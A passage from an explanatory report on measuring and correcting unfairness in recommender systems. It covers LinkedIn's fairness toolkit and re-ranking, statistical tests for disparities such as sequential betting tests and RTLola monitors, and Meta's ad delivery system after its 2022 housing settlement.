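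The interests of users and creators can also conflict. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which users often preferred gender-biased recommendations to "debiased" ones, even when they knew about the bias. More exposure can also harm creators by bringing them harassment from outside their usual audience. A monitor should report results for users and creators separately.

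### LinkedIn's Fairness Toolkit

LinkedIn has published more than most companies about how it measures its own recommenders. *LiFT* (Vasudevan and Kenthapadi, 2020) describes the LinkedIn Fairness Toolkit, which computes fairness measures on datasets too large for one computer. The toolkit is designed to take measurements from the training data, the training process, the finished model and the live service. At the time, it measured only the training data and the finished model, because LinkedIn's machine-learning platform let it attach only at those points. The paper leaves continuous measurement of live data for future work.

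The toolkit runs in batches, as part of regular model training. It reads each record's identifier, true outcome and model score, and joins them to a separate table of group labels. This join takes about half the computing time. The toolkit then computes the chosen measures for each group. To test whether a gap between groups could be due to chance, it uses a sample, since about 100,000 records are enough. The whole process takes only roughly a tenth of the computing resources needed to score the test data.

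LinkedIn first used the toolkit on three models, and the results show that such figures need careful interpretation. One model, which helps keep members safe, appeared biased against people of unknown gender in one country. This happened because LinkedIn had gender labels for very few members there, which made the estimates unreliable.

A second safety model caught a larger share of real cases for one gender than for the other, although its false-alarm rates were equal. This follows from arithmetic when real cases are more common in one group. Suppose 1% of records in group A and 2% in group B are real cases. If 90% of flags are correct in both groups, and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the other records in each, it must catch 89% of the real cases in A but only 44% in B. LinkedIn accepted the difference because human reviewers handled the cases the model missed.

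The third model, which ranks jobs, was equally accurate across genders and countries at placing relevant results above irrelevant ones, but this finding does not cover exposure.

In March 2020, LinkedIn also began checking every change to its site for effects on inequality, as Kahn (2020) reported in *LinkedIn tries to improve equality across its site*. It uses A/B tests, which give a change to a random sample of users and compare them with everyone else.

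### Equal treatment of equally qualified members

A toolkit can compute dozens of measures, so the company still had to choose one. Yu and Saint-Jacques (2022), in *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*, start from LinkedIn's stated aim of equal opportunity for equally qualified candidates. Software can't observe qualification directly, so they use what happens after a recommendation, such as whether a member applies for a job and the recruiter takes an interest. Their test compares members of different groups who have the same score $s$. If $Y$ is the outcome and $A$ the group, the requirement is

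$$E[Y \mid s, A=a] = E[Y \mid s, A=b] \quad \text{for every } s$$

A model has predictive parity if people with the same score do equally well on average, whatever their group. If women go on to do better than men with the same score, the model has underrated the women.

Comparing group averages can wrongly suggest bias. In one example, an employer hires everyone with at least a 60% chance of success, whatever their group. The people hired from one group succeed 75% of the time and those from the other 78%, because the second group has more people whose chances are well above 60%. The weakest person hired from each group has the same 60% chance, so the employer applied the same standard to both.

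Yu and Saint-Jacques tested early versions of two LinkedIn algorithms, both since retired, and found errors in opposite directions. InstaJob, which notifies members about new vacancies, scored women too high relative to men. With corrected scores, women would have received 22% fewer notifications and men 17% more, while the total outcome would have changed by less than 1%. People You May Know, which suggests connections, scored women too low, and the correction would have moved them up by an average of 0.43 places and men down by 0.37. These figures come from recalculations on past data, not live tests.

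LinkedIn then adopted predictive parity more widely. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues apply it to members who appear in recommendations, because places in a list are scarce. For members who receive recommendations, the company instead checks that each group gets a minimum quality of service. A gap between these groups can therefore persist as long as each one meets the minimum.

"People Also Viewed" suggests further profiles to someone looking at a member's page, and its model underrated women. Adding ordinary profile data to the model barely narrowed the gap, from 13.3% to 13.1%. Adjusting the scores separately for men and women eliminated the gap in offline tests. In a live A/B test, this adjustment also reduced the gap, and total actions on recommended profiles, such as clicks, rose by 2%.

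The team also checked whether greater visibility brought women more unwanted contact:

| Response by women | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a connection request | 20.3% | 23.4% |
| Replied to a message | 31.3% | 30.6% |
| Reported a connection request | 4.7 per 100,000 | 4.6 per 100,000 |

These figures are reassuring, but they are approximate because the same woman could appear in both corrected and uncorrected lists. Few published fairness tests follow the people affected this far.

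### What clicks can hide

Predictive parity compares a model's scores with clicks, applications and replies. If people's biases shape those responses, the model can pass the test and still reproduce the bias. Suppose recruiters contact 10% of the men they see but only 6% of equally skilled women. A model that predicts these rates correctly has a measured gap of zero, yet it ranks the women lower. Measuring exposure relative to relevance has the same weakness when the relevance scores come from clicks.

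InstaJob may be a real example. Yu and Saint-Jacques cite evidence that women are more reluctant than similarly qualified men to apply for jobs. That could explain why women had poorer outcomes than men with the same score. If so, the correction would have told women about fewer jobs because they were reluctant to apply. Yu and Saint-Jacques deliberately separate human bias from algorithmic bias, and propose addressing human bias by other means, such as telling applicants that they rank in the top 10%. This division of responsibility is coherent, but a user who never hears about a vacancy loses the opportunity whichever kind of bias was the cause.

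The operator also can't learn from clicks about people whom the system never shows. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues acknowledge that a well-qualified member of a group that rarely used the site may get a score near zero, never be shown, and so never get the clicks that could correct the score. They propose reserving some sessions, 5% in their example, to display members about whom the model has too little data, and then training on the responses. The improvements they plot are hypothetical. An operator could also ask experts to rate a sample of candidates without seeing names or photographs, and compare those ratings with the clicks.

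### Re-ranking to a target

Software can reorder the list to meet a target instead of correcting the scores. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how LinkedIn did this in its search tool for recruiters. The target for each gender is its share of all members who match the search. If 40% of the matching members are women, about 40% of the top results should be women.

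The algorithm, called DetGreedy, fills the list from the top. For place $k$ and a group with target share $p$, it works as follows:

1. Multiply $p$ by $k$. Rounding down gives the group's minimum number of candidates in the first $k$ places, and rounding up gives its maximum.
2. If any group has fewer candidates in the list so far than its minimum, choose the highest-scoring remaining candidate from the groups that are short.
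3. Otherwise, choose the highest-scoring remaining candidate from all groups that are still below their maximum.
4. Add that candidate and move to the next place.

Here is an invented search with a target of 40% women and 60% men:

| Place | By score alone | Minimum number of women so far | After re-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man, 0.95 | 0 | Man, 0.95 |
| 2 | Man, 0.93 | 0 | Man, 0.93 |
| 3 | Man, 0.91 | 1 | **Woman, 0.86** |
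| 4 | Man, 0.90 | 1 | Man, 0.91 |
| 5 | Man, 0.88 | 2 | **Woman, 0.82** |
| 6 | **Woman, 0.86** | 2 | Man, 0.90 |
| 7 | Man, 0.85 | 2 | Man, 0.88 |
| 8 | Man, 0.84 | 3 | **Woman, 0.78** |
| 9 | **Woman, 0.82** | 3 | Man, 0.85 |
| 10 | Man, 0.80 | 4 | **Woman, 0.75** |

At place 3, the minimum number of women is 40% of 3, which is 1.2 and rounds down to 1. The list has no women yet, so the algorithm chooses the highest-scoring woman. At place 4, the minimum is still 1, so the algorithm chooses the highest-scoring remaining man.

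The number of women rises from two to four, exactly on target, and the average score falls only from 0.874 to 0.863. But their share of exposure, by the formula, rises from 14% to just 33%. The algorithm adds a woman only when the minimum requires it, so women keep getting the later places. Meeting a representation target therefore doesn't guarantee the same share of exposure.

The target also counts only candidates who match the recruiter's search terms. If a requirement for ten years of unbroken experience excludes many capable women, they are missing from both the target and the results. The algorithm also uses gender directly, placing a woman with a score of 0.78 ahead of a man with 0.85. LinkedIn's 2023 framework therefore classes this kind of re-ranking as a product decision intended to make outcomes more equitable, not as equal treatment by the model.

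DetGreedy always meets its minimums when there are two or three groups and enough candidates in each, but it can fail with four or more groups. Suppose the targets are 35%, 35%, 15% and 15%, and the two smallest groups have the highest-scoring candidates, who take places 1 and 2. Both larger groups then need a candidate by place 3, but only that one place is left. Geyik and colleagues' other algorithm avoids this problem by planning several places ahead, though in simulations it lost more of the original ranking's quality. LinkedIn chose DetGreedy because it was simple and the company's data had no more than three values for gender.

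#### What runs for each search

Re-ranking has to finish before the recruiter sees the page, but most of the measurement can wait:

| Step | When it runs |
|---|---|
| Train the ranking model and check it with the Fairness Toolkit | In batches |
| Find matching members, count them by inferred gender and set the target | For every search |
| Score the matches with a first model and re-rank them | For every search |
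| Score the best of those with a second model and re-rank again | For every search |
| Compare outcomes between groups at the same score | In batches, once people have responded |

LinkedIn re-ranks after each of the two scoring stages. If it re-ranked only at the end, the first model might already have removed most of one group. Geyik and colleagues prefer re-ranking to retraining partly because it works with any model. It can also run after other rules that change the list, such as one that removes the recruiter's own colleagues.

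### The live test on recruiters

LinkedIn tested the method for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of recruiters. A random half got re-ranked lists, and the rest got lists ordered by score. The share of searches with representative results, in which each gender met its minimum at every position in the list, rose from 33% to 95%.

The researchers also measured skew, the logarithm of the ratio of a group's share of the results to its target share. Zero means the group is exactly on target. For the more under-represented gender in the first 100 results, average skew went from −0.259 to −0.011. The paper defines skew with natural logarithms, which would mean that gender went from about 77% of its target to 99%. But the paper's worked example appears to use base-10 logarithms, which would mean it went from 55% to 97%.

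The number of messages recruiters sent and the number that got a positive reply each changed by no more than 1%, and neither change was statistically significant. These results are good evidence that fairer representation did not noticeably harm the business. LinkedIn then introduced the method for all users of the tool worldwide.

The rise to 95% mainly confirms that the software worked, because the algorithm enforces the same minimums that define a representative search. It is much weaker evidence that women got more opportunities. The published results don't break down messages by the recipient's gender, and they don't cover interviews or hires. Recruiters could have scrolled past the added women and sent the same messages to the same men without changing the published figures.

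Counting messages by recipient in each half of the experiment would have answered part of this question. *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes* goes further, using a hiring simulation to measure who gets chosen, which no exposure measure can show. Its 1,079 participants each saw ten candidates, three women and seven men, in an order set by the job site TaskRabbit, by DetGreedy or at random, and then chose four.

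*An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* found minority groups under-represented near the top of many searches, so the 95% figure did not settle the question of representation.

### Controllers that keep a running total

DetGreedy re-ranks each search independently. A controller instead keeps a running total of each group's exposure across searches. If a group has fallen behind, the controller boosts it in the rankings that follow until it catches up.

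Chinta, Tran and Katukuri (2026), in *FARE*, built such a controller at the bank JPMorganChase. Its groups are categories of content, such as financial products, and it counts how often each one comes first. Suppose a category has a target of 20% but has come first in only 12% of lists so far. Its deficit is 8 percentage points, so the software raises its predicted click rate before sorting the next list. A category at 28% gets a reduction. In the simplest version, the size of the adjustment also depends on two other things:

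- **Time remaining.** Adjustments grow as the end of the measurement period approaches.
- **Uncertainty.** Adjustments are larger where the click prediction is less certain, because moving an item is less likely to cost clicks when the model was unsure where it belonged.

The team tested the controller on synthetic data and on logs from 27,285 users of a short-video service. Without it, individual categories came first in 11.5% to 28% of the synthetic lists and 15.1% to 23.3% of those built from the logs, compared with a target of 20%. The controller substantially reduced these deviations. Two more elaborate versions, which used machine learning to decide the adjustments, did worse than the simple rule when fairness was the only goal. Each of the two outperformed the other on one dataset.

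None of these rankings were shown to users. The loss in clicks comes from a model trained on the logs, which can only estimate how people would respond to a new order. The tests also covered at most ten categories, all of which appeared in every list. The problem is harder for a recommender that picks ten items from millions, because most items get no exposure at all.

Li and Hong train a small add-on that adjusts the scores of an existing recommender. It adds almost no delay, but because it learns its corrections in advance, it doesn't react to drifts in exposure during use as a controller would. They report large gains in fairness with negligible loss of accuracy on three public datasets, again without live users. Their default target gives every provider the same exposure, regardless of the number or quality of its items.

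Equal exposure may not lead to equal results. *The Order of Recommendation Matters* (Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues, 2025) simulates a platform where users see one creator at a time and follow a new one only if that creator is better than everyone they already follow. A creator who usually appears after a top creator gains few followers, even if shown as often as everyone else. The proposed remedy is to begin by showing each pair of creators in one order to half the users and in the reverse order to the other half.

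An outcome counts as fair to the third-best creator, for example, if that creator ends up at least third in followers. With the remedy, every creator got a fair outcome in at least 80% of simulated runs. Without it, the worst-off creator got one in 57% of runs when the platform favoured popular creators and 58% when it recommended at random. The model assumes that all users agree on who is best, which is rarely true of music or films. The remedy also helped less when the platform started with a bias, so it should help an established service less than a new one.

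The evidence for these controllers therefore comes from simulations and logged data. Meta runs a related controller on live traffic, but it adjusts bids in advertising auctions rather than the order of a list.

### What gets in the way inside companies

Methods for measuring and re-ranking have existed for years, and Yan and colleagues investigated why engineers find them hard to use. In 2022 they interviewed 11 people who build recommenders at seven large technology companies, each with more than a billion customers a year. The sample is small and excludes legal and fairness staff, so the interviews can reveal obstacles but not how common they are.

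The engineers found published measures hard to adapt to their systems and mostly invented their own. One engineer called these measures "intuition-based". A typical project produced more than five new measures. Few engineers documented this work, and about half of those interviewed had trouble reusing measures their colleagues had developed. Two teams at the same company could therefore report "fairness" figures that aren't comparable.

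Another obstacle was the number of groups, which several engineers said ran into the thousands, with too little data on most of them. The engineers also had no agreed procedure for deciding whose interests come first when groups conflict. Even when goals didn't conflict, engineers had to divide their time between them. One had to consider parity for job seekers in one region while checking that advertisers in several others followed different local rules.

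Old data can't fully predict how users will react to new recommendations, so many problems appeared only after launch. The company's fairness team usually first became involved then too, and most engineers said they could decide whether to act on its advice. They would normally remove a single feature if the team advised it, but anything that required a lot of work needed a wider discussion.

Better software would remove some of these obstacles. Vasudevan and Kenthapadi found that engineers adopt a fairness tool most readily when it is built into the system they already use, and they recommend concentrating on a few measures and groups. But the engineers Yan and colleagues interviewed also said that unfairness didn't count as an emergency the way an outage did. Such a company needs to name someone with the authority to act on a monitor's alarms, and to agree before launch how large a disparity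 justifies delaying other work.

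## Deciding when a measured disparity is real

Even if an assistant treats two groups identically, their measured results will differ a little by chance. The operator has to decide how large a gap must be, and how many users it must be measured over, before anyone acts on it.

### How many users a comparison takes

Statisticians usually plan a comparison around two error rates. A 5% significance level means a 5% chance of a false alarm when no gap exists, and 80% power means an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the planned size. For success rates near $p$ and a gap of $d$, the number of users needed from each group is about

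$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{2p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

Detecting a 2-point gap around a 50% rate takes about 9,800 users per group. If group B makes up 5% of traffic, the operator needs about 196,000 users in total to get 9,800 from B. Using every group A user, instead of only 9,800, makes A's average far more precise and reduces the total to about 103,000.

Suppose an assistant gains 10,000 new users a day, 500 of them from group B, and the operator knows each user's group and whether the assistant resolved their first request. Detecting a 2-point gap takes about ten days, while detecting a 10-point gap takes about ten hours. A vendor who promises to detect a 2-point gap within minutes needs either far more traffic or a high tolerance for false alarms. Wrong group labels lengthen the wait by shrinking the measured gap. If a 10-point gap shrinks to 6 points, as in the earlier example, the comparison needs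 2.8 times as many users.

The formula also assumes that results are independent. Fifty requests from one person provide much less information about a group than one request from each of fifty people, so the operator should count users rather than messages.

Counterfactual replay needs a different calculation because each request yields a pair of answers. Suppose the answers differ in the direction of a stereotype in 0.2% of pairs and in the opposite direction in 0.1%, for a net rate of 0.1%. Detecting that takes about 23,500 pairs, or five days at 5,000 chats a day with one pair each. Extra pairs from the same chat help less than pairs from new chats. Detection also takes longer if the judge model labels more chance differences as stereotypes, even if these errors are equally common in both directions. With rates of 0.6% and 0.5%, the net rate is still 0.1%, but detecting it takes about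 86,000 pairs.

### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

A 5% test has a 5% false-alarm rate only if the operator runs it once, at a sample size chosen in advance. If the operator tests ten times at even intervals as the data accumulate, and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm is about 19%. If each test used fresh data, the chance would be 40%. Henzinger and colleagues prove that anyone who keeps checking a standard confidence interval forever will eventually see it exclude the true value, even for a fair coin.

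Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, ran an ordinary test on real datasets after each new batch of data, without adjusting for the repetition. In the few cases where this detected unfairness sooner than their own method, it also raised false alarms around half the time or more. Halving the permitted risk of a false alarm at each successive test keeps the total from exceeding 5%, but by the tenth test the permitted risk is only 0.005%, so the test is slow to detect real gaps.

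### Testing by betting

Chugg and colleagues propose a sequential test based on an imaginary sceptic who bets that the system is unfair. She starts with a wealth of 1. In each round, one outcome arrives from each group, and $g_t$ is group A's outcome minus group B's. If 1 means "resolved" and 0 means "not resolved", $g_t$ is 1, 0 or −1. Before seeing the outcomes, she chooses a bet $\lambda_t$ between −½ and ½, which is positive if she expects group A to do better. Her wealth then becomes

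$$K_t = K_{t-1}(1 + \lambda_t g_t)$$

The monitor raises an alarm when the betting wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted chance of a false alarm. If $\alpha$ is 5%, the threshold is 20.

If the system is fair, $g_t$ averages zero, so bets chosen in advance make no money on average, and her expected wealth stays at 1 however long she plays. If she plans to stop when her wealth reaches 20, her expected wealth is at least 20 times the chance of getting there. Since her expected wealth is only 1, that chance is at most 5%. This result is called Ville's inequality. Because the limit covers every moment at once, the operator can check after each user, extend the test or stop early without raising the false-alarm rate.

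Any betting rule that uses only past outcomes keeps this guarantee, but a good rule makes her wealth grow faster when the system is unfair. The one in the paper starts with $\lambda_1 = 0$ and adjusts the bet after each round:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + 2.22 \times \frac{z_t}{1 + z_1^2 + \dots + z_t^2}, \qquad z_t = \frac{g_t}{1+\lambda_t g_t}$$

Results beyond ±½ are cut back to that limit. The formula as printed in the paper subtracts the previous bet instead of adding to it, apparently by mistake. Here are six invented rounds with the corrected version:

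| Round | Group A | Group B | $g_t$ | Bet | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Resolved | Not resolved | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Resolved | Resolved | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Resolved | Not resolved | 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | Not resolved | Resolved | −1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 5 | Resolved | Not resolved | 1 | −0.19 | 0.61 |
| 6 | Resolved | Not resolved | 1 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

After round 1, the formula gives a bet of 1.11, which the limit cuts to 0.50. In round 4 she loses half her wealth, so she switches to a small bet on group B and loses again. Group A has done better in four rounds and group B in only one, yet her wealth is below 1. Six rounds are too few to draw much of a conclusion, since she would need eight to pass 20 even if she bet the maximum and won every time.

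Small gaps take far longer to detect. With a 2-point gap around a 50% rate, a bettor who knew the ideal bet from the start would need about 7,500 rounds. The test's bettor has to learn that bet, and a worst-case bound in the paper's proof guarantees an alarm only after about 70,000 rounds if the observed gap stays at 2 points. The actual wait should fall between these two figures. An ordinary test needs 9,800 pairs but permits only one look at the data, so being able to check at any time can mean a much longer wait when the gap is small.

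In the paper's experiments, betting almost always raised the alarm sooner than ordinary tests with a comparable false-alarm rate, both on credit-default data with a gap of about 3 points and on insurance data with a gap of about 6.

Outcomes rarely arrive in pairs, one from each group. If 19 users from group A arrive for each one from group B, the bettor waits for the user from B and compares that user's outcome with the average of the 19. The method can also handle a sample that deliberately includes extra story requests or career questions, by weighting each outcome to match ordinary traffic. But large weights require smaller bets, which delay the alarm.

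### Monitors that report an interval

An alarm from the betting test doesn't show how large the gap is. The monitors in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* estimate its size with an interval after every event. They can estimate any measure calculated from event frequencies using arithmetic. Examples are the difference or ratio between two groups' approval rates, the same difference among only the people who would repay a loan, and "social burden", the average amount that qualified students spend to get into a college.

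Henzinger and colleagues assume that the system is a Markov chain, where the probability of the next event depends only on the current state, and that these probabilities never change. Under those conditions, the monitor can provide either a pointwise 95% interval, which has a 95% chance of containing the true value at any one chosen moment, or a uniform interval, which has a 95% chance of containing it at all moments simultaneously. An operator can safely watch the uniform interval continuously.

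The uniform guarantee requires a wider interval than the pointwise one. For 9,800 pairs of outcomes, the published formulas give a pointwise interval of ±2.7 percentage points for a difference between two rates and a uniform interval of ±6.2 points. Narrowing the uniform interval to ±2 points takes about 100,000 pairs.

Monitoring is much harder when the monitor can't observe the whole state, for example when it can see a bank's decisions but not its applicants' credit scores. The monitor then also needs an upper limit on how long the starting point continues to affect the system. In a simulated lending system with 171 states, the researchers used a cautious limit of about 170,000 steps. Estimating the gap in approval rates to within 10 percentage points would then have taken about a trillion observations, or more than 2,700 years at a million a day. A tighter limit would help, but there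 is no obvious way to calculate one for an assistant whose answers depend on stored memories and long conversations.

The 2023 monitors by Henzinger and colleagues estimate the current gap in a population that the system's own decisions are changing, instead of assuming the population is fixed. They need a "change function", a known rule for how much each event shifts a group's average. Suppose a group has ten members, and each repaid loan raises one member's credit score by 1 and the group's average by 0.1. The monitor sees three applicants with scores of 3, 2 and 4, and each of the first two repays before the next person applies. It subtracts the earlier shifts in the average (0, 0.1 and 0.2) from the scores to get 3, 1.9 and 3.8. It then averages these to 2.9 and adds back the total shift of 0.2, which gives an estimate of 3.1 for the current average. A plain average of the scores would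 be 3.0.

This method works when the change function is correct, and even then its guarantee is only pointwise. In the lending simulation described earlier, the monitor tracked the credit gap closely. But an assistant's operator has no comparable rule for how much one bad answer changes the chance that a non-native speaker will return.

Cano and colleagues show that a monitor can always calculate the average of past outcomes exactly, but it can't estimate the long-run average without making assumptions, because the system's behavior could change permanently at any time. Any estimate of the long-run average therefore depends on an assumption about how the system can change.

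### Writing a rule in RTLola

An operator also has to turn a fairness measure into code that runs on live data. RTLola is a language for this. Its input streams carry values such as decisions and group labels. Output streams calculate values from them, such as the approval rate over the past minute, and a trigger raises an alarm when a condition becomes true.

Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), in *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, used RTLola to check COMPAS, software that predicts whether US defendants will reoffend. Checking whether it identified reoffenders equally well in each group took 30 lines of code. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, added commands for conditional probabilities, which cut this to 13 lines, and built a visual interface that plots the results as they change. When the inputs are already simple yes-or-no values, the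 paper's trigger for equalized odds takes one line:

`trigger abs(y_hat.prob(given: g ∧ ¬y) - y_hat.prob(given: ¬g ∧ ¬y)) > ε`

Here `y_hat` is the system's prediction, `y` the true outcome, `g` membership of the group, and `ε` the largest permitted gap. The symbols `∧` and `¬` mean "and" and "not". The line compares how often the system wrongly predicts a positive outcome for each group. This covers only half of equalized odds, so a full check needs a second trigger with `y` in place of `¬y`.

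The trigger compares the measured gap with the threshold without allowing for chance. If the system hires the first two men and rejects the first two women, the gap is 100 percentage points. RTLola addresses this by starting each group with imaginary past cases. With 24 imaginary cases per group, half hired, the rates become 14/26 and 12/26, and the gap falls to 8 points.

Adding imaginary cases reduces early false alarms but doesn't limit them to a known rate. In simulations of university admissions, the right settings depended on how many applicants the researchers expected. With 54 imaginary cases and a threshold of 8.5 points, the monitor raised 1,031 alarms in 2,000 simulated rounds for an algorithm designed to equalise acceptance rates. Imaginary cases also hide disparities in small groups. If a group has 100 real cases with a 30% success rate, adding 100 imaginary ones at 50% raises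 its estimated rate to 40%, while the estimate for a group with 10,000 real cases hardly changes. An operator could avoid both problems by programming the bettor's wealth as an RTLola stream, since a stream can refer to its own previous value.

#### Moderation by language on Google Play

Baumeister and colleagues also connected FairMon to a public EU database in which large platforms must explain their moderation decisions. They calculated the daily share of automated decisions in each language for Google Play in December 2025. For English and Italian, the share stayed above 90%. For German, it often dropped below 80% but approached 100% at weekends. They suggest that the app store may have too few fluent moderators in some languages and rely too heavily on automation.

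The weekend pattern suggests that staff schedules affect who reviews German content. It doesn't establish that German speakers get worse decisions, because human review may be better or worse than automated review, and the type of content may differ by language. The plotted shares also have no margins of error. The example is more useful as evidence that outsiders can monitor a platform from public records if they choose their data carefully. Downloading one day of records took almost two hours, but downloading only the Instagram records needed for one of the checks took eight minutes.

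### Window length and drift

For the assistant with 10,000 new users a day, and rates near 50%, the tradeoff between a fast response and a small margin of error looks like this:

| Window | Margin of error | Gap shown one day after a 5-point gap opens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | ±4.5 points | 5.0 points |
| 7 days | ±1.7 points | 0.7 points |
| 28 days | ±0.9 points | 0.2 points |

A short window can therefore catch a large, sudden disparity, such as one caused by a faulty update, and a long window can catch a small, persistent one. An operator who wants to detect both kinds needs both windows and has to count them as two tests. Windows should usually cover whole weeks. On the Google Play data, a one-day window would show a different gap between German and English on Saturday than on Tuesday, even if the system had not changed.

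The betting test has no window, and its false-alarm guarantee holds even if both groups' success rates rise and fall together. Chugg and colleagues switched from a fair model to an unfair one after 400 rounds, and the test detected the change. But it would respond more slowly after several fair months, because the sum of past $z^2$ in the betting formula would be so large that each new outcome would barely change the bet. The operator can solve this by starting a new bettor at regular intervals, with a higher threshold to allow for the extra tests.

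### Outcomes that arrive months late

COMPAS predicts reoffending within two years, so nobody can confirm that a high-risk prediction was wrong until two years have passed without a new offence. When Baumeister and colleagues replayed the COMPAS records in date order, their monitor detected a gap between Black and White defendants in false high-risk predictions less than a month after the first confirmed results. They argue that a two-year wait matters little for software that courts use for much longer. But it matters a good deal to the defendants scored in the meantime, and it would matter more if the operator replaced the model every few months, because the monitor would then report on a version no longer in use.

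If the operator counts outcomes as they arrive, the early data will contain only reoffenders, because a new offence appears in the records immediately but confirming that someone has not reoffended takes two years. The operator should instead wait the same length of time for each person before adding them to the count. In the meantime, it can monitor measures that don't depend on outcomes, such as the share of each group that the system labels high-risk. A change in that share can't establish that the errors are unequal, but it can be a reason to review individual cases before the outcomes are known.

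### Many groups and many measures

Six groups form 15 pairs. An operator who compares every pair on four measures, separately for ten kinds of task, runs 600 tests. At a 5% significance level, about 30 of them would raise a false alarm if no disparity existed.

The simplest correction is to divide the permitted risk among the tests. With betting, each of the 600 bettors would have to reach 12,000 instead of 20. Wealth grows exponentially when a gap exists, so at a steady growth rate, reaching 12,000 takes only about three times as long as reaching 20. That could still lengthen a two-month wait to six months, so a monitor with a few carefully chosen measures will detect small gaps sooner.

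Chugg and colleagues reduce the number of tests by listing the groups in a row and comparing only neighbours. Six groups then need five tests, with a threshold of 100. If all neighbours are equal, all six groups are equal. But this shortcut fails if the operator permits small gaps. If groups A and B differed by 1.5 points, and B and C by another 1.5, tests with a 2-point limit would never detect the 3-point gap between A and C.

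### When a real gap is too small to matter

With 10 million users in each group, a gap of 0.05 percentage points is statistically significant, but it means the assistant fails one extra user in 2,000, and few operators would delay other work to fix that. With 200 users in the smaller group, the margin of error is about ±7 points, so a result of "no significant disparity" doesn't rule out a serious one.

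The operator should therefore choose a tolerance before collecting data, then compare the whole interval with it. If the interval lies entirely outside the tolerance, the gap is large enough to act on. If it lies entirely inside, the operator has evidence that any gap is small. If it crosses the boundary, there isn't enough data to decide, and the operator should report that instead of calling the system fair.

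A betting test can also allow a tolerance $\varepsilon$. One bettor wagers that group A is ahead by more than $\varepsilon$ and multiplies her wealth by $1 + \lambda_t(g_t - \varepsilon)$. Another makes the same wager for group B. The test reports a disparity when either bettor's wealth reaches $2/\alpha$, which is 40 for a 5% risk of a false alarm. The bet $\lambda_t$ must not be negative. The paper's stated range allows negative values, but a bettor could then build up wealth on a perfectly fair system by wagering that the gap is below the tolerance.

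A tolerance makes gaps just above it slow to detect. With a 2-point tolerance, a true gap of 3 points exceeds the tolerance by only 1 point, so detecting it takes roughly as long as detecting a 1-point gap without a tolerance.

### A worked alarm rule

Here is a rule for the assistant with 10,000 new users a day. It permits a gap of 2 points in resolved requests and limits the chance of any false alarm to 5% a year:

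1. When a user from group B arrives, subtract that user's outcome from the average outcome of the group A users since the last bet.
2. Update two bettors, one for each direction, with a tolerance of 0.02 and bets between 0 and ½.
3. Restart this pair every four weeks, or 13 times a year. Raise an alarm if either bettor reaches 1,040. The 26 bettors together have at most a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, because 26/1,040 = 0.025.
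4. Run another pair for the whole year, with a threshold of 80. This pair adds at most another 2.5%, because 2/80 = 0.025.

Suppose the assistant resolves 70% of requests from group A and 60% from group B. Bettors who knew the ideal bet would set off the four-week alarm in a little over a day. With a 5-point gap, they would take about eight days. With a 3-point gap, they would take ten weeks, so the four-week pair would usually miss it, but the yearly pair could detect it in a little over six weeks. Real bettors have to learn the ideal bet and will be slower, especially for small gaps. Before launch, the operator should insert artificial gaps into old data and measure the actual delays.

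After an alarm, the operator should estimate the size of the gap from new data, because the data that set off the alarm tend to exaggerate it. The operator should then compare the groups within each kind of task. Baumeister and colleagues mention a well-known puzzle in which a university appears to favour men although each department treats applicants equally, because men and women tend to apply to different departments. The gap between groups A and B might likewise disappear within each task, if group B asks more often about subjects that the assistant handles badly for everyone. The operator would then fix the gap by improving those answers.

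## Meta's ad delivery system and its measured effects

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, built the Variance Reduction System (VRS) to measure and correct disparities in who sees a housing ad while the ad is still running. VRS compares the gender and estimated race of the people who have seen the ad with those of the people who could have seen it. It then raises or lowers the ad's chance of appearing to the next user. Outside researchers have tested VRS on live traffic, which is rare for a correction of this kind.

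Ad delivery is a form of personalised recommendation. When a user scrolls to an ad space, Meta's software gathers the ads whose targeting criteria fit that user, predicts how the user will respond to each, ranks them and shows the top one. The main difference from a film recommender is that the ranking also depends on how much advertisers will pay. The fairness concerns are mostly consumer-side, because users lose out when they never hear about a flat or a mortgage.

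Either an advertiser's targeting choices or Meta's ranking alone can skew an ad's audience. Meta (2023) acknowledged that people's interests and activity could affect which groups see an ad even when advertisers can't target by gender, age or postcode.

### The 2022 settlement

The US housing department filed a complaint against Meta, then called Facebook, in August 2018. The Justice Department took the case to court on 21 June 2022, alleging that Meta's ad targeting options and delivery algorithms both broke the Fair Housing Act. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, this was the Justice Department's first case challenging algorithmic discrimination under that law. The court approved a settlement six days later. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the law then allowed.

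The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) gave Meta until the end of that year to build VRS and agree on numerical targets for it. Every four months, Meta had to report its results to the government and an outside reviewer, which Meta proposed and paid with the government's consent. If the government had judged the system inadequate, the agreement would have ended and the case would have gone to trial.

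The two sides agreed on targets in January 2023, and Meta launched VRS for US housing ads. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) reports that the company extended VRS to US employment and credit ads that October and planned to launch it in Canada by the end of the month. The settlement required VRS only for housing ads.

### Measuring the gap

VRS starts from the ad's eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting criteria and saw at least one ad of any kind on Meta's services in the past thirty days. It weights each person by the number of ads they saw in that time. A group's share of the weighted total is its eligible ratio. If an audience has equal numbers of men and women but the women saw three times as many ads, the eligible ratio is 25% men and 75% women. The baseline therefore reflects both the size of each group and how much time its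 members spend on Meta's services.

The delivery ratio is a group's share of the ad's own impressions, where an impression is one display of the ad to one user. The gap between the two ratios gives what Meta calls variance, which is unrelated to variance in statistics:

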